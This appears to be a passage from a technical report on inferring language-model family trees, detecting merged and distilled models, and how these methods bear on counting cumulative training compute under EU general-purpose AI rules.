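For the Model Atlas, Horwitz and colleagues replaced kurtosis with upload dates. The parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of more than 400,000 labelled relationships on Hugging Face. The figure may be lower for unlabelled models, since people can normally label a parent only if it is already on the site. Upload dates also don't show when a model was trained, so if someone re-uploads a deleted root, the copy will look newer than the root's derivatives.

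The atlas method also uses patterns in how people publish models. A developer who tries several settings on one parent produces siblings that may be closer to one another than to the parent, while one who uploads successive checkpoints produces a chain. To tell these apart, the program checks whether the models closest in weights are also closest in time. If they are, it treats them as a chain and links the model to its nearest predecessor. Otherwise it chooses the oldest of the near neighbours as the parent. It treats quantized copies and exact duplicates as having no children.

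The table shows the share of links that three methods recovered in real families.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach every model to the one with the most children | 15% | 25% | 37% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Atlas method | 79% | 80% | 85% |

Much of the gain comes from rules based on how people use the site. Without the rule about quantized copies, for example, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%. The test was easier than a full reconstruction, because the program could use the labelled parents of merges and the researchers had removed many of the childless models.

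If each link has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of three links is entirely correct 51% of the time, and a chain of six links 26% of the time.

### A third model as a witness

Li and colleagues work out which of two related models came first by comparing them with a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Different fine-tunes usually move the parent's weights in unrelated directions. Suppose the parent is at the point (0, 0) and two fine-tunes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The arrows from the parent to the fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The arrows from the first fine-tune to the parent and to the other fine-tune are only 45° apart, so their cosine is 0.71. The likely parent is the model in the pair whose arrows to the other two models have the lower cosine.

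The method gave the right direction in 95.3% of comparisons on the 176 language models with one witness, and in 99.4% when averaging over all available witnesses. A variant of the method found the root of each of the 16 families.

The signal is strongest when the child has moved a long way. If B is ten times as far from R as A is, and the two changes are unrelated, testing B with A as the witness gives cosines of 0 at R and 0.995 at B. Testing A with B as the witness gives 0 and 0.10, a much smaller gap. A compute rule depends more on the direction of large changes than of small ones, so this is encouraging, although distance does not measure compute.

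Telling parent-child pairs from sibling pairs is harder. Li and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair. The average family in their data has a root and ten derivatives. If all ten come directly from the root, the family has ten parent-child pairs and 45 sibling pairs. With the same error rate on both kinds, the test would correctly identify about eight parent-child pairs and mistake about eight sibling pairs for parent-child pairs, so about half of the parent-child links it reported would be false.

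An investigator could avoid working out the order of the models by finding the root model and attaching every other model directly to it, but would then lose the chains of modifications needed to add up compute. There is little evidence on how well such chains can be put in order. Li and colleagues correctly ordered all five of the three-step chains they trained themselves, but they had to know the base model.

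### Evidence from the models' answers

Two other methods from 2026 use the models' behaviour. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test one claimed parent at a time. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent's own training started from. This produces an artificial model representing what the fine-tuning changed or erased. They ask all three models the same questions, convert the answers into lists of numbers, and use a small trained network to combine the child's list with the artificial model's. If the claimed parent is the real one, the combination should closely match the parent's list.

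In tests on Llama 3.1 8B derivatives, the method correctly identified 97% of true pairs and wrongly accepted 2% of unrelated ones. The figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B were 99% and 1%. In families of image classifiers, the score fell with each generation, from 0.83–0.88 for a parent to 0.54–0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39–0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2.

A score that falls in this way could show how many steps separate two models. But for language models, Shang and colleagues used siblings as stand-ins for grandparents, so they haven't shown that the method can tell a real grandparent from a parent. They also didn't have Llama's original starting weights, so they used Llama 3.1 8B itself as the starting point and its fine-tunes as the parents. The Llama results therefore don't cover the step from a root to its first derivatives.

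*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) recovers a whole tree without looking at the weights, using only the probability that each model assigns to a given text. Fine-tuning raises this probability for the training examples, and the model's descendants tend to keep some of the increase.

For each ordered pair of models, the main method, TRACE-Edge, measures how the average log-probability on each task changes from the first model to the second. The pair's score is the largest rise minus either the second-largest rise or the largest fall, whichever is bigger. Suppose someone fine-tunes a root model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation. Between the mathematics model and the final model, only translation improves, say by 0.6, so the score is 0.6. Between the root and the final model, mathematics improves by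 0.8 and translation by 0.6, so the score is 0.2. The mathematics model therefore scores higher as the parent. The method then finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested TRACE-Edge on 25 trees, each made up of seven or nine language models that they had trained themselves. It found the right parent for 74.0% of models when it had the actual training examples, and 55.8% when it had only similar ones. Attaching every model to the root would get about 32%. For both results, the investigator also had to know the root and the full list of possible tasks. When the program had to estimate the root, accuracy fell to 71.0% with the actual examples and 47.5% with similar ones.

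A simpler method, which needs access to the weights, did better on the same trees. It linked models by the distance between their weights and recovered every link, but not the direction of each link. An investigator who knows the root can work out the directions, because every link must lead away from it. The new method is therefore more useful for models that people can reach only through an online service, or as a second source of evidence. Real families are also harder to reconstruct than these trees, because they have duplicates and missing members.

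### When a generation is missing

Ogawa and colleagues assume that the collection contains every model in the tree, with no intermediate generation missing. MoTHer and the atlas method have the same limitation in practice, because they draw arrows only between the models they are given.

Suppose B's maker never publishes B but sells it to a company, which fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens and releases the result as C. An investigator who sees only R, A and C will probably record C as a child of R and count two steps as one.

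| | Steps | Compute added to R (FLOP) | Modifiers on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | R → B → C | 4.8 × 10²² | B's maker and C's maker |
| Public tree, using the figure from C's maker | R → C | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | C's maker |
| Public tree, with a perfect estimate of all the added compute | R → C | 4.8 × 10²² | C's maker |

If the investigator relies on what C's maker reports about its own fine-tuning, the estimate of added compute will be 10,000 times too low. If the investigator could somehow estimate all the added compute from the weights, the total would be right, but B's training would be attributed to C's maker. Had B's maker used 6 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, its modification would have taken 40% of R's compute, and the only modifier to exceed the one-third criterion would be missing from the tree.

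A missing generation can also make the rule get the direction of descent wrong. Suppose a second company fine-tunes the private B and releases D. If B is 10 units from R, and C and D are each one unit further in directions of their own, the arrows from R to C and D point almost the same way, with a cosine of 0.99. The arrows from C to R and D have a cosine of only 0.07, so with D as the witness, the rule would make C the parent of R. More witnesses, an upload date or knowledge of the root could correct this. The high cosine at R is also a clue that C and D may share an unseen ancestor, although similar training data might have the same effect.

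Other possible clues are that performance on two tasks has improved since the nearest public ancestor, or that the best available parent has a score more typical of a grandparent. But one developer who trains a model on two tasks in a row could leave much the same traces as two developers who each train it on one. The weights and answers may show that something happened between R and C, but not how many developers were involved.

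Nobody knows how many intermediate models are missing. Some have been deleted, and others are in the private collections of companies and research labs. Horwitz and colleagues say these collections hold many more models than the public sites do.

### Candidate trees for an investigation

A regulator can still use these methods to decide whom to ask. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that produces a shortlist of a model's possible ancestors, with a chosen limit on the chance of missing one. The program tests whether any candidate is significantly closer to the model than the remaining candidates are on average. If so, it moves the closest one to the shortlist and tests again, stopping when no candidate is significantly closer. In an experiment with two true ancestors among 50 candidates and a 5% limit, the shortlist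 contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average.

Qiu and colleagues see such tools as a way to screen models before more expensive checks, such as review by human experts. A regulator could take the shortlist, use upload dates and witnesses to suggest the arrows, and attach the error rate from the relevant tests to each one. Those rates come mostly from families with public labels and few long chains, so they may be too low for the cases that matter most. The 5% limit also applies only to ancestors among the candidates. B was never public, so it can't be on C's shortlist, however well the program works. The regulator would have to ask C's maker which weights it started from.

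## Finding the ingredients of a merged model

Most methods for reconstructing a family tree assign each model one parent, so they miss at least one of the models that went into a merge like M. An investigator has to find every parent to calculate M's cumulative compute, and can sometimes also recover the proportions in which M's maker mixed them.

### How people merge models

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If A's share is α, M's weights are α × A + (1 − α) × B. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, treats each table of weights as an arrow and moves along the arc between the two parents' arrows rather than along the straight line. The difference is usually tiny. If two arrows of equal length have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the point halfway along the straight line is only about 0.25% closer to the origin than the point halfway along the arc.

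Task arithmetic starts from the parents' shared base model, W₀, and adds the changes that each fine-tune made to it:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀) + …

Each bracket is a task vector, the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, and each λ sets how much of that difference to add. TIES and DARE alter the task vectors before adding them. TIES keeps only the largest changes, and where two parents would change a weight in opposite directions, it uses only one of the directions. DARE deletes changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it keeps 60% of them, a change of 0.06 has a 60% chance of becoming 0.10 and otherwise becomes zero, so its average is still 0.06.

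*MERGE³* (2025) presents an automatic search for good merge recipes that runs on consumer graphics cards. It uses only fine-tunes of Mistral 7B, because the parents of a merged model normally need a common base. In *Arcee's MergeKit*, Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024) describe methods for merging independently trained models, which they note are much less widely used. They also describe "passthrough" merges, which stack whole layers from different models without averaging anything. Goliath-120b is a well-known example.

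Averaging two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight. For models the size of R, with 8 billion parameters, that is 2.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, half the compute R's developer used per training token.

### How common merges are and what mergekit records

Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 merges on Hugging Face on 3 February 2026, about 2% of the 685,139 models in their lineage network. The network also had 243,502 fine-tunes and 270,177 adapters. The merge count leaves out merges whose makers named no parents, and it probably includes some models that aren't merges in the sense used here. One of their examples is an NVIDIA model that handles images and text. Its listed parents include an image encoder and a language model, and it would make no sense to average the weights of those two.

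Merges matter more than one would expect from the 2% figure, because people build on them. Horwitz and colleagues found that merged language models had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by downloads of their descendants. Merges also take so little compute that people can make them in bulk. The page for one merge, *TheTop 7B DPO S2 v0.2*, links to a collection of 1,292 experimental merges.

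Many people use Arcee's *mergekit*, a free program that runs on an ordinary processor. The user writes a short recipe file listing the method, the parent models, each parent's share, and the base model if the method needs one. The program merges the models and writes a basic model card, which the user can edit or replace before uploading. The recipe is often uploaded with the weights. For instance, mergekit-community's *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq* has a 433-byte recipe alongside 16.1 GB of files. If the parents are also public, anyone can rerun the recipe and compare the result with the uploaded weights. This is a better check than any statistical test, though a merge that used DARE would have to be rerun with the same random deletions.

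A recipe may still not identify every ingredient of a merged model. The two recipes in *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) list Llama 3.1 70B, a DeepSeek model based on Llama, and "SFT-v1". SFT-v1 is presumably the team's own fine-tune, but an outsider couldn't find it from the name alone. mergekit can also run several merges in sequence, using the output of one as an input to the next, so an uploaded model may be built from intermediate merges that nobody published.

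### Why merges break a family tree

The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network has 299,490 models, or 44% of the total, and contains BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B, three base models with no common ancestor. If every model had one parent, each group would have exactly one root, so models with several parents must have joined these families. Laufer and colleagues suggest that merges could eventually connect almost every model on the site. A model doesn't inherit the compute of every other model in its group, though. M's total includes only the training upstream of M, with R's pretraining counted once.

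A merge can also gain capabilities for almost no compute. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of combining a coding model with a Japanese-language model to get one that can code in Japanese. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Their merge using the SLERP method beat both original models on all six benchmarks they report, three medical and three general. A merge of the same two models using DARE and TIES did worse than the chat model on five of the six.

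Broader tests of merging have had less impressive results. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) found that merges of Qwen2.5 models typically performed between their two parents. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit and colleagues, 2026) tested merges of 2 to 12 public fine-tunes for each of four base models, and found that task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved performance. A cumulative total that includes all the parents' training compute may therefore overstate what a typical merge can do.

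### How modelDNA recovers the shares

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, which compares small samples of models' weights, can also estimate each parent's share in a merge. The estimate relies on most merging methods producing a weighted sum of the parents, or something close to one. This includes task arithmetic if the base model counts as a parent with a share of 1 minus the sum of the λs. TIES and DARE alter individual weights, but the weighted sum still holds approximately on average.

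If the full weights obey such a sum, so do modelDNA's samples, because they come from the same positions in every model. For a merge with a sample y and candidate parents with samples x₁, x₂ and so on, the shares α₁, α₂ and so on should satisfy

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Bin Adil and Aamir report that finding the shares by regression, which picks the values that leave the smallest squared error, fails on the raw samples. The candidates all have the same base and their cosine similarities are usually above 0.99, so their lists of numbers are nearly identical. This makes the problem badly conditioned, meaning that small errors can change the estimated shares a great deal.

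Their solution is to require the shares to add up to 1. The share of one model, preferably the base, is then 1 minus all the others, and the equation becomes

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

where x₀ is the base's sample and each β is the share of one fine-tune. The large part that all the models have in common has dropped out. What remains is a regression on task vectors, which are much easier to tell apart. In data from Li and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between the changes that two fine-tunes had made to the same parent was only 0.0006.

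The table shows a version with four weights, in which someone has made M from 70% A and 30% B.

| Model | Weights | Difference from R |
|---|---|---|
| R | (5, −2, 1, 4) | none |
| A | (5, −1.8, 1.4, 4) | (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0) |
| B | (5.4, −2, 1, 3.8) | (0.4, 0, 0, −0.2) |
| M | (5.12, −1.86, 1.28, 3.94) | (0.12, 0.14, 0.28, −0.06) |

A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.996, but their differences from R are at right angles. Only A changed the second and third weights, and M has 0.14 / 0.2 = 0.28 / 0.4 = 70% of those changes. Only B changed the first and fourth, and M has 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.06 / 0.2 = 30% of those. The shares add up to 100%, so R's share is zero. In real models the changes overlap and contain noise, so the regression finds the shares that best fit about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix.

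A good fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge, because almost any mixture of its close relatives resembles it. modelDNA therefore calculates what fraction of the error left by the best single parent disappears when it allows a mixture, which Bin Adil and Aamir call the gain. The gain is close to 1 for an exact merge, as in the example, and about 0.4 for a merge that someone later fine-tuned. A fine-tune that isn't a merge can reach about 0.25 by chance, so the tool reports a merge only if the gain is at least 0.30.

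### Tests on three published models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three Mistral 7B-family models whose makers had published how they made them.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | SLERP of two fine-tunes, with shares that vary by layer | layer-by-layer shares correlate with the recipe at 0.999 (attention) and 0.970 (feed-forward) | merge |
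| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES on three fine-tunes, with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | further training of Monarch-7B | share of 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys | single parent |

In NeuralPipe's recipe, the second parent's share of the attention matrices rises from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, with a dip on the way. Its share of the feed-forward matrices follows the opposite curve, from 1 to 0. The tool recovered both curves from samples alone. Its largest error for the attention matrices was 0.048. For the feed-forward matrices, it deviated mainly in the first layer, where the parents are nearly identical and no method could tell their shares apart.

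The tool also gives overall shares of 64% and 36% for NeuralPipe's two parents, whereas the recipe's settings average 50% for each parent across the layers. The figures presumably differ because the regression gives more influence to layers where the parents differ more. So even a very accurate reconstruction doesn't produce a single, unambiguous share for each parent.

For Monarch-7B, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the published ones, but the gain was only 0.219. DARE had kept 60% of the changes and enlarged them, which added noise about as large as the task vectors themselves. Two of the three parents were also very similar, with a correlation of 0.987 between their task vectors. A lower threshold would have correctly classified Monarch as a merge, but it would also have misclassified some ordinary fine-tunes as merges. An investigator who already has reason to suspect these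 three parents could use the shares, but the result is weak evidence that Monarch is a merge.

### When the method fails

The regression can only divide a model among the candidates on its list. When the list for AlphaMonarch contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch itself, the tool gave one of the grandparents a share of 0.44. The gain was too low for a merge verdict, but anyone who looked only at the shares could have concluded that AlphaMonarch was a merge of the listed models in those proportions. An investigator who added up compute from that list would have included much of the older training but missed any compute added in making Monarch.

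modelDNA doesn't yet suggest candidates for this step. Its ordinary scan recognised AlphaMonarch's family but not that there was a merge in its ancestry. It will probably miss most merges in the same way, because it looks for matches in different families and most merges combine fine-tunes of the same base. The shortlist program of Qiu and colleagues could supply candidates, but no one appears to have tested the two together.

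Near-identical parents are hard to tell apart even if the list of candidates is complete. If two candidates have almost the same task vector, a merge with 60% of the first and 10% of the second looks much like one with 10% of the first and 60% of the second. modelDNA gives a warning when the correlation between two task vectors exceeds 0.95. Li and colleagues' data include three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from different accounts, whose changes have cosine similarities of at least 0.9999. Confusing such models may hardly affect the compute total if they are copies or had nearly the same training, but it could lead a regulator to contact the wrong person.

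modelDNA rejects merges that change the number of layers, because it compares layer 20 with layer 20 and doesn't search for a different alignment. This limit may be easy to remove for passthrough merges. For *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), researchers joined layers from a base model to layers from its chat version without any averaging or training. Each layer in such a model is an exact copy of a parent's layer, so a program that compared every layer with every other should find the sources, unless someone trained the model afterwards.

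### Other ways to detect a merge

Ritch's Spanner already works after some changes of this kind. Duplicating layers leaves its angle at zero, and a model with half its layers from one version of Qwen3-1.7B and half from another was 9° from one parent and 14° from the other. An equal average of the same two versions was about 8° from each, roughly half the 16° between them. A merge in which DARE deleted 90% of the changes was about 45° from each parent, much further than a typical fine-tune. Spanner can therefore show that a merge is related to a suspected parent, but it doesn't estimate how much each parent contributed or show which model came first.

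The witness method of Li and colleagues can help order the models in a lineage. With one witness, it placed merges of two sibling models below their common root in about 96% to 97% of tests, but it doesn't identify the siblings.

*AttnDiff* (2026) compares how models distribute their attention over a text. For a merge of three models, the similarity scores between the merge and its parents were 0.973, 0.956 and 0.9996. These scores are encouraging, but a sibling model that contributed nothing to the merge might also score highly because it comes from the same base model.

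Developers could also watermark their models by adding statistical patterns to the text the models produce. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) tests such watermarks on merges with parent shares from 0.1 to 0.9. A watermark that survives merging could identify a parent without access to the merged model's weights, but only if the parent's developer added it before release.

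### What the shares mean for compute

A recovered recipe identifies the models whose training belongs in the total. If M's maker names only A, the recipe adds B and the 4.8 × 10²² FLOP of its continued pretraining. The investigator still has to find out how much compute each parent used, because the regression doesn't measure it. Knowing the parents also helps to judge what a merge can do. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, predicted the benchmark results of language models from Hugging Face, and including information about how the models were related raised the correlation with the actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

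A model's weight in a merge does not measure its share of the compute. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* gives two recipes, one with a weight of 0.2 for the DeepSeek model and 0.6 for SFT-v1, and the other with those two weights swapped. Both merged models inherit the same training, so their cumulative compute is the same.

Multiplying each parent's compute by its share would also give absurd results for some merges. Ritch tested one that adds 1.5 times a fine-tune's task vector to the base. The merged model is then a weighted sum of 150% of the fine-tune and −50% of the base, but the −50% can't mean that someone undid half of the pretraining.

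There is a better case for ignoring parents that contribute less than some minimum share of a merged model. Under the Commission's rule, the training behind any merged weights counts, so mixing 1% of a very large fine-tune into a model would add all of that fine-tune's compute to the total while probably changing the model very little. But a regulator couldn't enforce a very low minimum with current tools. In the Monarch test, modelDNA estimated the base model's share at −0.01 when the true share was zero, and its largest error for a parent was 0.011, so it couldn't reliably distinguish a 1% ingredient from one that was absent.

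## Distilled models and training on another model's outputs

Distillation passes on some of a teacher's abilities without copying its weights. The student S has a different design from its teacher M and started from random weights, so a weight fingerprint can't link the two. Fingerprints may fail even when a student starts from its teacher's weights. In Ritch's comparison, the two pruned and distilled models hardly resembled their originals.

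Many distilled models get their starting weights from one model and their training text from another. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for example, started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was then trained on answers generated by DeepSeek's R1. Comparing weights could lead an investigator to the Qwen model but not to R1.

### Training on probabilities and training on text

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In one form of distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give 90% to "Paris", 3% to "the" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. The student learns from all of these, so it gets more information from each position than it would from a text that continues with "Paris". The developer needs the teacher's probabilities,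 which usually means having its weights. The method is simplest if both models divide text into the same tokens.

In the other form, the student trains on text that the teacher has generated. The training itself is ordinary, and it works with any teacher that people can query. This form is harder to trace because people can save, sell or publish the text, and someone who trains on it later may not know which model generated it.

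The teacher uses about the same amount of compute either way. It runs each token forward through its weights but skips the backward pass, so it needs about 2 × P × D operations instead of 6 × P × D.

### The total for S

Suppose S has 1 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 200 billion tokens written by M, which has 8 billion parameters. Three amounts of compute could count towards S:

| Part | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
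|---|---|---|
| Training S | 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹¹) | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Generating the text with M | 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹¹) | 3.2 × 10²¹ |
| All the training that led to M | M's cumulative compute | 7.68 × 10²³ |

The total is 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP if only S's own training counts, 4.4 × 10²¹ with generation, and about 7.72 × 10²³ with the teacher's lineage. The largest figure is more than 600 times the smallest and is the only one above 10²³ FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

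Generation takes more compute than training here because the teacher has eight times as many parameters as the student. If the developer keeps only one generated answer in ten, obtaining the same 200 billion tokens takes ten times as much generation compute, or 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. S's total, excluding the teacher's lineage, would pass 10²³ FLOP only if M generated about 31 times as much text as S's developer kept.

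### Should the teacher's training count?

Under the final EU guidelines, the European Commission counts only the part of a teacher's compute used to generate the text. It counts this only in the cumulative total, and only if the text is not publicly accessible. S is therefore far below 10²³ FLOP under either of the Commission's definitions of training compute.

Under the exclusion, someone who trains M's weights further inherits 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP in the cumulative count, while someone who trains a new model on M's text inherits none of it. The exclusion can also leave a student model well below the systemic-risk threshold when its teacher is above it. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a teacher with 400 billion parameters, then uses it to generate a trillion tokens for a student with 70 billion parameters. Generating the text takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student takes 4.2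 × 10²³, so the student's total is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole" and argue that accounting standards may be of little use unless they close it. Their example is DeepSeek's V3 model, whose widely quoted training budget of $6 million left out the cost of R1, one of its teachers. According to their comparison of accounting rules, the Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models. If so, the Commission reversed its position in the final text.

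The DeepSeek example also shows that distillation can create a loop in a lineage graph. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, but V3 also learned from R1. Presumably the teacher was an early version of R1, built on V3's pretrained weights before V3 was finished. Counting compute by training event can avoid this problem, but a program that traces model names from child to parent would loop forever.

For S, Casper and colleagues would probably leave out the teacher's training too, because M falls under their exemption for open resources. They would still count the compute that S's maker used to run M, which gives 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. So their proposal closes the loophole for a company that distils its own private model, but not for unrelated developers who distil one another's open models.

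It's less clear how they would treat another company's closed teacher model. They want developers to count the queries they buy and to estimate any compute they can't know, but that seems to mean the compute used to answer the queries.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest an adjustment that doesn't require the teacher's total. They recommend that regulators consider a compute saving of up to about ten times for models developed with the help of an existing one, including by distillation. Multiplying S's own training compute by ten gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, still below 10²³. A regulator would need to know that S had a teacher, but not which one. The drawback is that the factor would be the same if M's total were a hundred times as large. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

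The case for counting the teacher's compute in full is strongest when one company makes both models. If the teacher weren't counted, the company could train a very large model, keep it private and release only a distilled copy with a small official total. The company can also do the count because it has all the figures. The case is weaker when the developers are unconnected, because a small student doesn't acquire everything its teacher can do and its developer may be unable to find out the teacher's compute.

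The EU can still regulate a distilled model that is more capable than its compute suggests. According to the Commission, a model below 10²³ FLOP is still a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on criteria other than compute. Both routes require someone to notice and evaluate the model, and a compute threshold is meant to reduce the need for that.

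### Public synthetic data

The exclusion for public text can give two identical student models different cumulative totals. The total is 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP if S's maker keeps the 200 billion tokens private, but 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP if another developer trains the same model on a published copy.

The Commission's reason is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This is hard to dispute, since a developer who collects web pages can't tell how many of them a model wrote, let alone which model. But the wording doesn't depend on who published the data, so a company could generate a dataset, publish it, train on it and leave the compute used to generate it out of its total. Publishing the dataset would give it to competitors too, which would probably discourage most companies.

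### Why models trained on the same web text look related

When the weights are no help, an investigator can compare what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrow a method from population genetics for this. They give each model 128 short fragments of mathematical text or code, ask it to continue each one 32 times, and record the first four characters of each continuation. For two models with continuation probabilities P₁ and P₂, the similarity is

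S(P₁, P₂) = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where the sums run over all fragments and continuations. This is the same cosine that other researchers use on weights. A standard algorithm then turns the similarities into a family tree.

The method takes 4,096 short queries per model. It correctly reconstructed the tree for five Mistral descendants whose makers had published their origins, although it misplaced the root when the fragments were code. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped models by family, but it mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, which come from three different organisations. Yax and colleagues point out that each was trained on a version of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages.

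This happens because a language model learns to predict its training text, so two models that learn from the same pages tend to make similar predictions, even if neither was built from the other or trained on its outputs. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured the strength of this effect by giving 32 models 250 short prompts, mostly factual ones such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and taking the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near the end of its calculations. The score for a pair of models is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two, averaged over the prompts. If two lists of 20 share ten tokens, the score for that prompt is 10/30, or 0.33. The corrected score subtracts the overlap that the two models show on unrelated prompts.

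| Relationship | Pairs | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| R1 distillation and the base model it started from | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that share only training data can be at least as similar as models that share weights. GPT-2 and OPT, which different organisations trained separately on overlapping web text, had a similarity score of 0.40, slightly higher than the R1 distillations had with their base models. Lighter fine-tuning leaves a much stronger resemblance, and Qwen2.5-32B and its chat version scored 0.81.

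A better score wouldn't solve this, because no calculation that uses only the outputs can distinguish between two histories that produce the same outputs. Similar answers from S and M could mean that S trained on M's text, that both trained on the same websites, or that S trained on websites that had published M's text.

In Wu and colleagues' tests of the R1 distillations, output similarity was more useful for finding a student's base model than for finding its teacher. For each of five students, the base model whose weights it started from was among the two closest of 33 candidates, though it was the closest for only one student. Wu and colleagues also compared 13 models' answers with those of DeepSeek-V3. The R1 students as a group did not clearly agree with V3 more than the other models did (p = 0.13), and one of the Qwen3 models agreed with it more often than any of the students did.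 The effect of distillation was visible only in a before-and-after comparison, in which agreement with V3 rose from 69% for a Llama model to 79% for the R1 student made from it.

### Tests for a particular teacher

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use this kind of comparison to identify a student's likely teacher. They collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how much more probability the student assigns to each teacher's answers than an earlier version of the student does. If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.4 to −0.9 for teacher X's answers and from −1.4 to −1.2 for teacher Y's, the gains are 0.5 and 0.2, so X is the likelier teacher.

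The test identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, and from ten candidates for seven public models that had learned from R1. Without the earlier version, the raw probabilities identified the teacher of only two of the 19. The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. A rule that counted the teacher's whole lineage would therefore need to set a minimum amount of teacher text. Otherwise, 32 answers from M could add 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP to the total for a model that had learned almost nothing from it.

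Deciding whether a model had a teacher at all is harder than choosing among candidates. Rawat and colleagues need a threshold to decide this, and the right threshold depends on the teacher. They detected the teacher for 13 of the 19 students, but for only one of the seven taught by a Llama model that doesn't write out its reasoning. When they set the threshold without using any students of the teacher in question, and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in five of 19 cases. The test also failed completely on the R1 students when the researchers hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, which are all that users of some closed models can see.

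S has no earlier version except its random starting weights. A model with random weights assigns about equally low probability to all text, so subtracting its score would leave little more than the raw probabilities, which performed badly.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SCOUT, a method that needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech to profile each candidate's habitual sentence patterns. It then checks whether the student is closer to one candidate than the other candidates usually are to it.

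SCOUT was tested on 12 models that other groups had made by further training R1's students, and it identified R1 as the teacher of all 12. Ten of them had not been trained on any new text from R1. This matters for a cumulative total because the trace of a teacher can survive into the next generation. However, R1 was always among the candidates in this test. In a separate test, SCOUT detected the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the real teacher was removed from the list of candidates, SCOUT did not name another model for any of the students.

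Jang and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply when the candidates include close relatives of the teacher. For S, the test might confuse M with R, A or B. This could lead a regulator to the wrong developer, but the compute total would change little because R accounts for 94% of M's cumulative compute. A more serious problem is that later fine-tuning can make the teacher unrecognisable, so a negative result doesn't show that a model had no teacher.

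Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, propose a test that gives a p-value for whether a model was distilled from a suspected teacher. They train 50 models on the teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The test correctly classified every distilled and independent suspect, even though single answers hardly distinguished the two groups. It still worked, though less clearly, when the teacher's text was paraphrased.

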